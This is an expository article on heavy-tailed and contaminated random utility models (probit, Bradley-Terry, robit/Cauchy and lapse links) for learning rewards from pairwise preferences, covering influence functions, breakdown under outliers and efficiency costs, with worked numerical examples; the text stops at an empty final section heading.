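# Heavy-tailed and contaminated random utility models for learning preferences

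## Background: how assumed noise turns choices into rewards

In a random utility model, each option has a utility, the sum of a fixed reward and a random noise term, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. Psychologists began using such models in the 1920s to measure sensations and opinions. Economists later applied them to decisions such as which occupation to enter or how to travel to the shops. Developers of language models now use them to turn human judgments about which of two answers is better into numerical scores. In all of these fields, analysts want to know the rewards but observe only the choices, so the rewards they infer depend on what they assume about the noise.

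### From noise to choice probabilities

Take two options, A and B, with rewards r(A) and r(B) and noise terms e(A) and e(B). The chooser takes A when r(A) + e(A) exceeds r(B) + e(B), which is the same as saying that e(B) − e(A) is smaller than r(A) − r(B). The difference in rewards is the reward gap. The difference in noise is a random number, and the probability that a random number falls below a given value is its cumulative distribution function at that value. With F for that function,

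P(A over B) = F(r(A) − r(B)).

The link function F turns a reward gap into a choice probability. If the two noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, F is symmetric, meaning F(−t) = 1 − F(t), so a gap of zero gives a probability of one half. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes F as encoding the comparison noise and points out that each choice of F leads to a different training objective for the reward.

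The noise need not reflect mistakes by the chooser. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a survey of these models, McFadden (1976) noted that two explanations of the noise lead to the same formula. In one, a single person draws a fresh set of tastes at every choice. In the other, each person has fixed tastes, and the randomness comes from which person the experimenter happens to ask. If each person answers only once, the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

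The oldest assumption is that the noise is Gaussian. Louis L. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), started from the fact that an observer who compares the same two handwriting samples several times does not always prefer the same one, because the impression each sample makes fluctuates. If the fluctuations are independent Gaussians with standard deviation s, their difference is Gaussian with standard deviation s√2. This gives the probit model, whose link is F(t) = Φ(t / (s√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution.

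Thurstone defined the psychological scale as whatever spacing of the samples makes the fluctuations normal, so the bell curve was part of the definition rather than a discovery about the mind. He considered this definition testable because he expected only one shape of noise to give consistent spacings across many samples. He held that experimental data easily rule out a rectangular shape, and suggested trying a triangular one and others. Showing which shape works would be, he wrote, "perhaps the most fundamental discovery" in psychological measurement.

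The main rival to the Gaussian is the Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function is exp(−e^(−x)). It yields a simpler link. Write w(A) for e raised to the power r(A), and w(B) likewise. The probability that B's utility stays below some level u is exp(−w(B)e^(−u)), and the density of A's utility at u is w(A)e^(−u) exp(−w(A)e^(−u)). Multiplying the two and integrating over all u gives the probability that A wins:

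P(A over B) = ∫ w(A) e^(−u) exp(−(w(A) + w(B)) e^(−u)) du = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by w(A) gives the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), where t is the reward gap. The pairwise model with this link is the Bradley-Terry model.

Historically the formula came before the noise. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and in 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom which says, roughly, that the odds between two options stay the same when other options join the menu. The Gumbel story arrived in the 1960s. Thompson and Singh (1967), whom Hamilton and colleagues credit with it, imagined a sensation as the product of very many small stimuli: if the mind averages them the result is Gaussian,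 and if it registers only the largest the result is, for most familiar kinds of stimulus, Gumbel. McFadden reports a converse, that independent and identically distributed noise reproduces Luce's model only if it is Gumbel. (The 1976 text calls this distribution "Weibull", a name that now belongs to a different one.)

None of this is evidence that real choosers have Gumbel noise. The logistic link spread largely because it has a closed form and a tidy theory. Current work on language models uses both Gumbel and Gaussian noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for instance, presents a Gumbel reward model alongside a Gaussian one that has a separate noise level for every answer.

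### Fitting rewards to comparisons

The usual way to estimate the rewards is maximum likelihood, which selects the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Each comparison contributes the logarithm of F evaluated at the chosen option's reward minus the rejected option's, and the estimate maximizes the sum of these logarithms over the dataset. For example, if the dataset contains only one pair and 75 of 100 people choose A over B, the best fit sets F(gap) to 0.75, where the gap is A's reward minus B's. In the Bradley-Terry model, that gap is ln 3, or about 1.10.

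With many options, the rewards have to be consistent with one another. Hamilton and colleagues show that a Bradley-Terry fit with a free reward for each option predicts exactly as many wins for each option as it actually had. They also give the condition for the estimates to be finite. However the options are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other. An option that wins every comparison breaks this condition, and its estimated reward is infinite. Without any upsets, the data would give the order of the options but not the distances between them.

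A language model can produce endless different answers, so developers cannot fit a separate reward for each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the field, describes the standard solution, in which a neural network converts each prompt and answer into a list of features and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. If developers hold the features fixed, fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the features of the two answers being compared. In practice, they train the network and the weights together. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same logistic likelihood, but it trains the language model directly on comparisons and expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities.

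Choices determine the reward gap divided by the scale of the noise, but not the reward's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every reward changes no gap and hence no probability, so the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between rewards have meaning. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every reward and every noise term doubles every utility and leaves every choice the same.

Analysts deal with this by fixing the noise scale in advance, and that scale becomes the unit of reward. Thurstone used the standard deviation of the impressions, which makes the 75-to-25 split above a gap of 0.95. The Bradley-Terry figure of 1.10 for the same split is in units where the Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28.

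Fixing the unit causes problems when the noise differs from case to case. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) gives a Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise scale, which is larger when the request is ambiguous. Multiplying the rewards and the noise for one prompt by the same positive factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. A 60–40 split may therefore reflect a small difference in quality between two answers or a large difference with heavy noise, and we can't tell which from pairwise choices alone.

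The scale also matters when the reward has a meaning outside the model. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) treats the reward as the logarithm of a person's subjective probability density, so it keeps the noise level explicit. An analyst who assumed twice the true noise would double the log-density and therefore recover the square of the person's density, normalized to integrate to one.

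### Outliers when the data are choices

An outlier in a set of measured heights can be an extreme value, such as 17 metres typed instead of 1.7. A choice between two options has no extreme values, since the record can only show one option or the other. In *Robust discrete choice models with t-distributed kernel errors*, a study of transport choices, Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021) therefore define an outlier relative to a model, as an observation that is unexpected under a standard, non-robust one. Below, an outlier means a choice to which the fitted model gives a very low probability.

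Outliers and errors are therefore different sets. A slip between two nearly equal answers is an error, but no model will identify it as an outlier, because either choice was likely. A sincere choice can be an outlier without being an error if the analyst never recorded the reason for it, as when someone takes the slow bus over the fast train because a friend is on the bus.

Krueger and colleagues trace aberrant choices to respondents who tick the wrong box, deliberately or not, and to software that mislabels the choice, as when a smartphone travel survey records the wrong means of transport. They add that some choices look aberrant only because the analyst knows little about what drove them. *BayesMallows* (2019), the guide to a software package for ranking data, attributes contradictory preferences, in which someone ranks x below y, y below z and z below x, to inattention, uncertainty, confusion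 and people changing their minds during data collection. For language-model data, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds fatigue, lack of expertise, unclear instructions and the design of the rating interface.

The best recent evidence on how common this is comes from ratings, not pairwise choices, so it bears on the question only indirectly. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of ratings that one annotator had given to the same or nearly the same material. In the PRISM dataset, 136 of 683 such pairs (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a stock greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, and the 47 suggests careless reading. In a second dataset, PluriHarms,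 the raw figure was 35.7%, but some of those prompt pairs differed in meaning. Among pairs with the same meaning, about 29% had ratings more than 15 points apart.

Inattention explains only part of this inconsistency, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Changing the shape of a link function can soften the effect of stray choices but will not correct a shared bias like this, because the function treats the two options of a pair symmetrically.

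### One surprising choice under four assumptions

Standard models handle outliers poorly because Gaussian and Gumbel noise make it almost impossible for a person to choose an option with a much lower reward. Heavy-tailed and contamination models treat such choices as unlikely but still plausible. The Student-t model, also called robit, replaces the Gaussian link with the cumulative Student-t distribution, whose tails grow heavier as its degrees-of-freedom parameter falls. With one degree of freedom, it becomes the Cauchy model, in which the chance of choosing the lower-reward option shrinks only in proportion to one over the reward gap as the gap grows. A contamination model, after the statistician Peter Huber, keeps the ordinary link for most choices and attributes a fraction epsilon of them to a separate error process. In the simplest case, these errors are lapses, which are choices made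 by coin flip regardless of the reward gap.

Suppose the chooser picks an option whose reward is 5 lower than the other's. Each link measures reward in its own unit, so a fair comparison requires a common scale. One way to get it is to rescale each link's reward axis so that its slope at a gap of zero is 1/4, as in the logistic link. The links then give nearly the same probabilities for near-ties and differ only as the gap widens.

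| Link | Probability of the worse option at gap t | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | Φ(−0.627t) | 0.105 | 0.0009 | 0.0000000002 |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^t) | 0.119 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Cauchy | 1/2 − arctan(0.785t)/π | 0.180 | 0.079 | 0.040 |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 0.05 + 0.9 / (1 + e^t) | 0.157 | 0.056 | 0.050 |

(The lapses flatten the last link slightly, to a slope of 0.225. Stretching it back to 1/4 lowers its entry at a gap of 5 from 0.056 to 0.053.)

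At a gap of 2, the probit and logistic figures are close, which is consistent with Hamilton and colleagues' remark that the two models usually give very similar fits. At a gap of 5, they differ almost eightfold. A wrong choice is then a one-in-1,200 event under the probit model, one in 150 under the logistic, one in 18 with lapses and one in 13 under the Cauchy. Maximum likelihood looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable, so under the probit link a single wrong choice pulls the estimated gap strongly downward from 5. The strength of this pull depends on the shape of the tail, and statisticians measure it by the influence of a single observation.

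An analyst who allows for more errors than people make will misjudge how far apart the options are. Suppose that people pick the worse option in only one of every 150 such comparisons. A logistic model fits this rate with a gap of 5. The Cauchy model needs a gap of about 61 because its tail falls so slowly, and the model with 10% lapses cannot fit it at any gap because its error rate never falls below 5%.

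Replacing the noise distribution therefore raises three questions. The first is how far wrong choices can still move the learned reward. The second is which parts of the reward and of the noise are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would determine them. This is hard to settle because a heavy tail and a constant rate of lapses can produce similar choice probabilities at a reward gap of 5. The third is how hard the estimate is to compute. The Bradley-Terry likelihood is concave in the rewards, so a search cannot get stuck at a false peak, but a likelihood that replaces it may not have this property.

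## How far a wrong choice can move a fitted reward

One wrong choice can reverse the sign of a reward weight or barely change it. The effect depends on how surprising the choice is under the fitted model, how much the two options differ in their features, and how much other data the analyst has. Changing the noise distribution changes only the effect of surprise. Heavy-tailed and lapse models therefore protect well against wrong choices between options whose fitted rewards are far apart, but less well when the options have very different features and nearly equal fitted rewards.

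### The influence of one comparison

Take again a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Let θ be the vector of weights, and let x be the features of the chosen option minus those of the rejected one. The fitted reward gap is then θ·x, which is negative when the chooser took the option with the lower fitted reward. Now add one comparison to the dataset and give it a small weight c. The new estimate maximizes

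L(θ) + c log F(θ·x),

where L is the log-likelihood of the existing data. At the maximum the gradient of this sum is zero. The added term contributes c s(θ·x) x to the gradient, where s(t) = F′(t)/F(t) is the slope of the logarithm of the link. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition with respect to c, and then setting c to zero, gives the influence function:

influence of x = M s(θ·x) x.

The matrix M is the inverse of the curvature of L (its matrix of second derivatives, with the sign reversed) at the original estimate. It is the same for every comparison the analyst might add, and it shrinks as data accumulate. (In DPO, the gradient of the model's implicit reward gap takes the place of x.)

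Chuanhai Liu (2002) derived this formula in *Robit Regression*, a draft paper on the Student-t model, and compared links by the product of the slope and the gap, s(t)t. The comparison depends on how this product behaves as t goes to minus infinity, that is, as the choice becomes more surprising.

- Under the probit link, s(t) is close to −t, so the product grows as the square of the gap.
- Under the logistic link, s(t) = 1/(1 + e^t), which approaches 1. The product grows in proportion to the gap.
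- Under a Student-t link with ν degrees of freedom, F(t) falls as |t| to the power −ν, so s(t) is close to ν/|t| and the product tends to −ν. Liu's draft prints this limit as ν + 1. By L'Hôpital's rule the limit is that of 1 + t f′(t)/f(t), where f is the Student-t density, and this equals 1 − (ν + 1). The draft omits the 1 and the sign.

Liu did not treat lapses, but the same calculation works for them. With a fraction ε of coin-flip choices, F(t) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)/(1 + e^(−t)). For a very surprising choice, the numerator of s(t) is about (1 − ε)e^t, while the denominator never falls below ε/2. The slope therefore goes to zero exponentially, fast enough that its product with the gap also goes to zero.

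For the four links compared earlier, on the same common scale, the size of the product is as follows.

| Link | Chosen option worse by 2 | by 5 | by 10 | by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 2.2 | 10.7 | 40.2 | 3,928 |
| Logistic | 1.8 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Cauchy | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 1.20 | 0.53 | 0.008 | 0.000 |

At a gap of 2, a wrong choice has more influence on the fitted reward under the lapse model than under the Cauchy model. Under the lapse model, a choice has almost no influence only when a lapse is a much more likely explanation for it than a close call.

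Writers on robustness use the word "bounded" for different properties. The logistic link has a bounded slope, since s(t) never exceeds 1, and this bounds the influence if the features are also bounded. *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization* (2007) gives a result of this type for kernel methods, where the influence is bounded exactly when the loss has a bounded slope, which is true of logistic loss but not of squared error. If features can be arbitrarily large, a bounded slope leaves the influence unbounded, and the analyst needs a slope that falls as the gap grows.

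A redescending method goes further, since the influence of an observation falls to zero as it becomes more surprising. Student-t links do not have this property. Momozaki and Nakagawa (2022), in *Robustness against outliers in ordinal response model via divergence approach*, point out that under these links a large outlier has a constant influence, however extreme it is. They also prove that for answers on an ordered scale, such as "oppose", "neutral" and "approve", maximum likelihood is not redescending whatever distribution the noise has. The theorem does not apply to the lapse model because its link levels off at ε/2, whereas the cumulative distribution of ordinary noise must fall to zero.

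A ranking can be unstable even when every vote has bounded influence. On leaderboards that give each language model its own Bradley-Terry score, the feature difference x has a 1 for the winner, a −1 for the loser and zeros elsewhere, so it is never large. Yet Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing 2 of 57,477 human votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. They used influence to find the votes that mattered most, then removed them and refitted the scores to check. In those two votes, the second-place model, a version of GPT-4, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those losses, it overtook the leader, another version of GPT-4.

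Removing so few votes changed the leader because the top two were nearly tied. When Huang and colleagues instead removed 1% of the votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On MT-bench, where experts had judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

### An example with 103 comparisons

Far greater damage is possible when feature differences vary in size. Take a reward with one feature and one weight. In 100 comparisons the options differ by 1 on the feature, and people choose the higher option 80 times. In three more comparisons the options differ by 100, and people choose the lower one each time. Perhaps someone entered the feature in the wrong unit, or the interface swapped the answers. The maximum-likelihood weights are:

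| Model | Weight from the 100 | Weight from all 103 |
|---|---|---|
| Probit | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| Logistic | 1.39 | −0.02 |
| Cauchy, unit scale | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Logistic with 10% lapses | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Under the logistic model, three comparisons out of 103 reverse the sign of the weight, and a single such comparison is enough to do so, bringing it to −0.008. The weight falls by about a fifth under the Cauchy model and is unchanged to any practical number of decimal places under the lapse model.

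The lapse model's weight of 1.61 is higher than the logistic model's 1.39 because the lapse model assumes that 10 of the 100 ordinary choices were coin flips, 5 landing on each side. That leaves 90 considered choices, split 75 to 15, and the logistic weight for odds of 5 to 1 is ln 5, or 1.61. The three strange comparisons point the other way and do not cause the increase. If nobody lapsed, the correct weight is ln 4, or 1.39, and the lapse model overstates it by 16% however many comparisons the analyst collects.

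The influence function describes the Cauchy fit well. It gives a change of about −0.10 for each strange comparison, which predicts a weight of 1.09 after three. For the logistic fit it gives −6.25 each, which predicts a weight of −4.9 after only one, but the actual estimate stops just below zero. The prediction is too large a drop because influence is a rate of change, accurate only when the added comparison counts for a small amount. Once the weight reaches zero, all options have the same reward and the strange choice is no longer surprising, so lowering the weight further would improve the fit very little.

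One strange comparison is enough to make a weight of zero fit better than the original weight under the logistic model, while it takes four under the Cauchy model and seven under the lapse model. Moving the weight to zero lowers the log-likelihood of the 100 ordinary choices by 19.3 units under each model. Keeping the original weight lowers the log-likelihood for every strange comparison, by about 139 units under the logistic model, nearly 6 under the Cauchy model, and at most 3.0 under the lapse model because of its 5% floor.

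With the fourth comparison, the Cauchy estimate jumps from about 1.1 to −0.02, because its likelihood has a second peak just below zero that is now the higher one. The influence function doesn't predict such jumps because it only describes behaviour near the current estimate. Even a redescending method can therefore fail when enough bad observations agree with one another.

### How the logistic estimate fails

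Daryl Pregibon's *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (1981) described the maximum-likelihood fit of a logistic regression as extremely sensitive to outlying responses and to extreme points in the feature space, and developed diagnostics to find them. In 1982, according to Hobza (2008), Pregibon replaced each observation's deviance, which measures how improbable it is under the model, with a function that grows only like the deviance's square root. For a very surprising choice the logistic deviance is proportional to the gap, so with this change the choice's influence, slope times gap, grows like the square root of the gap, which is slower but still unbounded.

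*The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator in the Logistic Regression Model* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proved that if a logistic regression estimate is finite, it stays within a finite bound when any fixed number of outliers is added. An earlier paper had claimed that outliers could make the estimate arbitrarily large, as a single outlier can in linear regression. Outliers can instead shrink the weights towards zero. For a model with d features and an intercept, 2d well-placed outliers are enough to bring all the weights as close to zero as one likes, however large the original dataset is. The breakdown point, the smallest fraction of contamination that can ruin an estimate, therefore tends to zero as the dataset grows.

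The most dangerous observations, which Croux and colleagues call bad leverage points, have extreme feature values and a response opposite to the one those values predict. Croux and colleagues added one to a classic medical dataset of 39 observations, in which the volume and rate of breathing predict whether blood vessels in the skin constrict. Before the addition, the two fitted weights were 5.22 and 4.63. As the added point moved further out, both weights went to zero, and the share of observations that the model classified correctly fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing.

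Collapse is also harder to notice than explosion, because a logistic estimate's standard errors explode when the estimate explodes but not when it collapses. In a reward model, weights near zero make people seem almost indifferent between all options, and an analyst could easily mistake that for a finding about the people.

The proof of collapse extends to heavy-tailed links, although it needs far more extreme data. The proof places the outliers so far out that any appreciable weight produces more loss on at least one of them than setting every weight to zero would. This works for any link, including the Cauchy link, under which a surprising choice can become arbitrarily improbable. But under the Cauchy link the loss grows only with the logarithm of the gap. In the example with one feature, a single bad comparison would need a feature difference of more than 50 million to collapse the Cauchy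 model's weight. Under the lapse model the loss is bounded, so six bad comparisons do not bring the weight to zero, however extreme they are.

### When the features differ but the rewards do not

Liu inferred from the bounded product of slope and gap that the influence as a whole is bounded under a Student-t link. This follows with one feature but not with two or more, because s(θ·x)(θ·x) measures only the part of the pull that lies along the fitted weight vector θ. In *On a class of binary regression models and their robust estimation*, Hayashi and Eguchi (2025) use essentially the same number to compare links and correctly note that a bounded influence function makes this number bounded, "but not vice versa".

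A counterexample needs only two features. Let both fitted weights be 1 and the link be the unit-scale Cauchy. Someone chooses an option that scores 100 higher than its rival on the first feature and 101 lower on the second. The reward gap is −1, so the model gives this choice a probability of one in four, which is hardly an outlier. The slope at that gap is 0.64, and slope times gap is −0.64, which is inside Liu's limit. But the influence is M times the vector (64, −64). If the differences are 1,000 and −1,001 instead, the gap and the slope stay the same but the vector is about ten times as long, and larger differences can lengthen it without limit.

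Changing the link would not help, because every link in the table has a positive slope at a gap of −1 (0.61 for the model with 10% lapses), and the product of a positive slope and an unbounded feature difference is unbounded. A link function depends on the features only through the reward gap, so it takes the same value for a near-tie between similar options as for an equally close one between very different options.

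*Robust link functions* (Scalera, Iannario and Clara Monti, 2021) examines which links give bounded influence with and without extreme features, and its condition has the same problem. In Momozaki and Nakagawa's restatement for the feature weights, u g′(u)/g(u) must stay finite as u grows, where g is the noise density. Student-t noise satisfies this condition, while Gaussian and logistic noise do not. The condition concerns what happens as the reward gap grows, but in the counterexample the gap stays at −1.

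In the counterexample, raising the first weight from 1 to 1.01 closes the reward gap, so one full comparison of this kind will move the weights far less than its influence suggests. The logistic weight in the earlier example stopped near zero for the same reason. The counterexample refutes the general claim of bounded influence, but it does not show that Student-t fits are fragile on ordinary data.

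*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (2026) repeats the claim that the Student-t link is more robust than the logistic and probit links when labels are flipped, citing Liu for the original proposal. The 2026 paper's theorem assumes features with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, which makes huge feature differences rare. Even under this assumption, the advantage depends on which labels are flipped. A heavy tail reduces a flip's pull on the fitted reward when one answer is much better than the other, but when the two are about equally good, the pull is the same under the Cauchy, logistic and probit links once they share a common scale.

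An analyst has to look at the features directly to guard against extreme ones. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, argues for bounding the influence of both surprising responses and extreme features, and proposes an estimator with a separate set of weights to reduce the effect of each. In simulations with 50 or 100 observations and two features, Victoria-Feser reversed some of the responses, replaced some feature values with 10, or did both. Reversing 1% of the responses was sometimes enough to bias the ordinary logistic fit, whereas the robust estimators withstood at least 3%. When the errors were in the features, the estimator with both sets of weights performed best. The results depended heavily on the true coefficients. For one set of coefficients, even the ordinary fit stayed almost unbiased with up to 5% of the responses reversed, and Victoria-Feser had no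 explanation for the difference.

### What robustness costs when the data are clean

If people choose according to a logistic model, they will occasionally pick a much worse option, and how often they do so is good evidence of how large the weights are. A robust method discounts these choices along with the errors, so it needs more data than maximum likelihood to reach the same precision. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, which is the variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate divided by the variance of the robust estimate when the logistic model is true.

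The loss is easy to calculate for a method that keeps the logistic link but changes the fitting criterion. Hayashi and Eguchi study a family of such criteria, including one that minimizes the squared difference between each recorded choice, coded as 1 or 0, and its fitted probability. This criterion is redescending in the reward gap. In the example with 103 comparisons, it gives a weight of 1.39 with or without the three strange ones, so it also avoids the lapse model's upward shift.

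Now suppose that the true weight is 1, that there are no errors, and that the comparisons are spread evenly over feature differences of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Write v for p(1 − p), where p is the true choice probability. Maximum likelihood gives each comparison an information of x²v. Least squares multiplies each comparison's contribution to the fitting equation by a further v, which is small when the choice is easy. Its efficiency works out as

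(Σ x²v²)² / (Σ x²v³ × Σ x²v) = 0.66.

With least squares, the analyst would need about 50% more comparisons to match maximum likelihood. Most of the loss comes from the comparisons with differences of 3 and 4, which supply over half of the information in the maximum-likelihood fit but get almost no weight in least squares.

Milder versions of the squared-error criterion lose less efficiency. The criterion is one setting of a method with a tuning parameter. At zero, the method is maximum likelihood, and larger values discount improbable observations more strongly. Ghosh and Basu (2014) extended the method to logistic regression in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, and they report robust estimates with little loss of efficiency. Victoria-Feser set the loss in advance by tuning every robust estimator to an efficiency of 85%, which means needing about 18% more data than maximum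 likelihood.

Croux and colleagues simulated 1,000 clean samples of 100 observations, with two features that each had a true weight of 0.141. They compared ordinary logistic regression with a robust version that ignores points far out in the feature space. The mean squared errors of the two weights were 0.0055 and 0.0048 for the ordinary fit and 0.0103 and 0.0094 for the robust one. Croux and colleagues call the two procedures almost equivalent, and for prediction they were, since both classified between 63% and 64% of the observations correctly. But the robust fit's mean squared errors were nearly twice as large, which is a considerable drawback for anyone who wants the weights themselves.

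Adding 11 bad leverage points to each sample cut both weights by over 80% on average in the ordinary fit and by about 4% in the robust fit. The robust fit's mean squared error was about half the ordinary fit's, whereas on clean data it was higher. The robust fit also discards extreme points that lie on the correct side. In preference data, these would include comparisons in which one answer is plainly better and the annotator chose it.

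## Student-t and Cauchy utility noise

The Student-t model keeps the structure of the probit model but gives the link a tail of adjustable weight. With ν degrees of freedom, the probability of choosing A over B at a reward gap of t is

P(A over B) = F_ν(t) = ∫ C (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2) dx, integrated from −∞ to t.

The constant C = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (√(πν) Γ(ν/2)) makes the total probability 1, where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The degrees of freedom, ν, need not be a whole number. The tail falls as the gap to the power −ν, so a tenfold larger gap makes choosing the worse option about 100 times rarer when ν = 2, 10 times rarer when ν = 1, and only about a fifth rarer when ν = 0.1.

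With one degree of freedom, the integral is 1/2 + arctan(t)/π, which is the Cauchy link. As ν goes to infinity, the link approaches the probit. With about seven degrees of freedom, it is close to the logistic link. Liu found numerically that dividing the gap by 1.5484 brings F_7 to within about 0.0006 of the logistic probability.

This match is close in absolute terms, but the relative error is large in the far tail. At a gap of 5, the worse option has a probability of 0.0072 under the rescaled F_7 and 0.0067 under the logistic link. At a gap of 10, the probabilities are 0.00017 and 0.000045, a ratio of nearly four. Seven degrees of freedom also give little protection against wrong choices. When the chosen option is worse by 10, the product of slope and gap is 6.1, compared with 10.0 under the logistic link and about 1 under the Cauchy link. Liu suggests five or six degrees of freedom as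 a compromise between robustness and similarity to the logistic model.

Statisticians noticed that the Student-t and logistic distributions are similar before they used the Student-t link for robustness. Liu reports that Mudholkar and George observed in 1978 that a Student-t distribution with nine degrees of freedom has the same kurtosis, a measure of tail weight, as the logistic. In 1993, Albert and Chib proposed a Student-t link with eight degrees of freedom and a sampling algorithm for fitting it. Liu named the model "robit" and argued for it on grounds of robustness.

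*Parametric Links for Binary Response* (Koenker and Yoon, 2006) treats the degrees of freedom ν as a parameter to estimate. Koenker and Yoon were promoting neglected links; their web search returned 2.8 million hits for "logit" and 433 for "cauchit". Routine software now exists. *Robit regression in Stata* (Newson and Falcaro, 2023) describes a command in which the user sets ν in advance.

### A hidden noise level for every comparison

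A Student-t variable is a Gaussian variable with a random variance. If q has a gamma distribution with shape ν/2 and rate ν/2, and therefore mean 1, then a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/q has a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The robit model is therefore a probit model in which every comparison has its own hidden noise level. For a given q, the probability of choosing A is Φ(t√q), which is close to 1/2 when q is small and the noise is large. Averaging over q gives F_ν(t).

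The analyst never observes q, but the choice gives some information about it. Let t now be the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one. Liu showed that the expected value of q after seeing the choice is F_(ν+2)(t√(1 + 2/ν)) / F_ν(t). For the Cauchy model this simplifies to

1 + [t / (1 + t²)] / [π/2 + arctan t].

This is 1 at a tie and 1.07 when the chosen option is better by 5. It falls to 0.14 when the chosen option is worse by 2, and to 0.026 when it is worse by 5. Liu's fitting procedure uses these values as weights in a regression on reconstructed utilities, so a choice that is worse by 5 counts like an observation with nearly forty times the usual noise variance.

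Analysts can also use low weights to identify outliers. Liu fitted the model to the 39 breathing observations that Croux and colleagues used, and identified three outliers from the weights. To test how much the results under each link depended on outliers, Liu removed two of them and recomputed the probability that the rate of breathing has a larger coefficient than the volume. Removing them raised this probability from 0.68 to 0.99 under the probit link and from 0.91 to 0.96 under the Cauchy link.

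A noisy moment may be a lapse of attention, but the same link results if q varies between people or prompts and each is sampled once. Pooling prompts with different noise scales, like those in the model of Khorasani and colleagues, may therefore produce a heavy tail even if the noise within each prompt is Gaussian. The tail matches a Student-t exactly only if q follows a gamma distribution, which statisticians chose for convenience.

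### Noise on each option and noise on the difference

The robit link assumes that the difference between two noise terms has a Student-t distribution. Independent Student-t noise on each option does not generally produce such a difference, but independent Cauchy noise does produce a Cauchy difference, just as independent Gaussian noise produces a Gaussian one. The characteristic function, a transform that identifies a distribution, is e^(−|s|) for a standard Cauchy. Taking the difference of two independent copies of a symmetric variable squares the transform. The result, e^(−2|s|), belongs to a Cauchy with twice the scale, so the choice probability at utility difference t is 1/2 + arctan(t/2)/π.

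With three degrees of freedom the argument breaks down. The characteristic function is (1 + √3|s|) e^(−√3|s|), and its square is

(1 + 2√3|s| + 3s²) e^(−2√3|s|).

A Student-t with three degrees of freedom and twice the scale has the same expression without the 3s² term. Only that scale matches the exponential factor, and only three degrees of freedom match the tail, so the difference is not a Student-t variable.

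The practical error is moderate because a very large difference almost always comes from one very large noise term, so the difference has a tail with the same power as each noise term's and twice the height. A Student-t link with three degrees of freedom needs a scale of 1.6 to match the true link near ties. Its tail is then 1.6³, or about 4.1, times as high as a single noise term's, so it gives very surprising choices about twice their true probability.

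If the two options share one hidden noise level, the difference between their noise terms is exactly Student-t, since it is a Gaussian difference divided by a single √q. Even when uncorrelated, the two noise terms are dependent, because a large error about one option makes a large error about the other more likely. A shared level suits an annotator who is tired throughout a comparison, while independent noise suits one who misreads a single answer.

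### More than two options

In *A Generalized Continuous-Multinomial Response Model with a t-distributed Error Kernel*, Dubey, Bansal and colleagues (2020) used shared noise levels to build what they describe as the first Student-t model for choices among several options. They gave every option the same degrees of freedom because the distribution of a combination of Student-t variables with arbitrary degrees of freedom is unknown.

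Krueger and colleagues write their multinomial robit model in terms of utility differences, subtracting the utility of one of the J options, the reference, from each of the others. The chooser picks the reference if all J − 1 differences are negative, and otherwise the option with the largest difference. The noise in the differences is a vector of correlated Gaussians divided by √q, with one q for each choice and one ν for the whole model.

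Their generalised model gives each difference its own q and its own degrees of freedom. It can represent a population that chooses predictably between the bus and the car but often makes unexpected choices about the bicycle. However, changing the reference, for example from the car to the bus, would produce a different model, because subtracting two differences with separate hidden noise levels does not in general give a Student-t variable.

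The choice probabilities in both models are integrals without a closed form. Peyhardi (2019), in *Robustness of Student link function in multinomial choice models*, avoids the integrals by starting from the link and not from noise on utilities. For each option j other than the reference J, this model sets

P(j) / (P(j) + P(J)) = F_ν(r(j) − r(J)).

Among people who choose either j or the reference, in other words, the share choosing j follows the two-option formula. With a logistic link this gives the standard multinomial logit model, the extension of Bradley-Terry to several options, and any reference yields the same probabilities. With a Student-t link the reference matters, because the odds between the bus and the train depend on the features of the car if the car is the reference. (The two-feature counterexample given earlier also applies to Peyhardi's proof of bounded influence.)

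### Results on simulated choices

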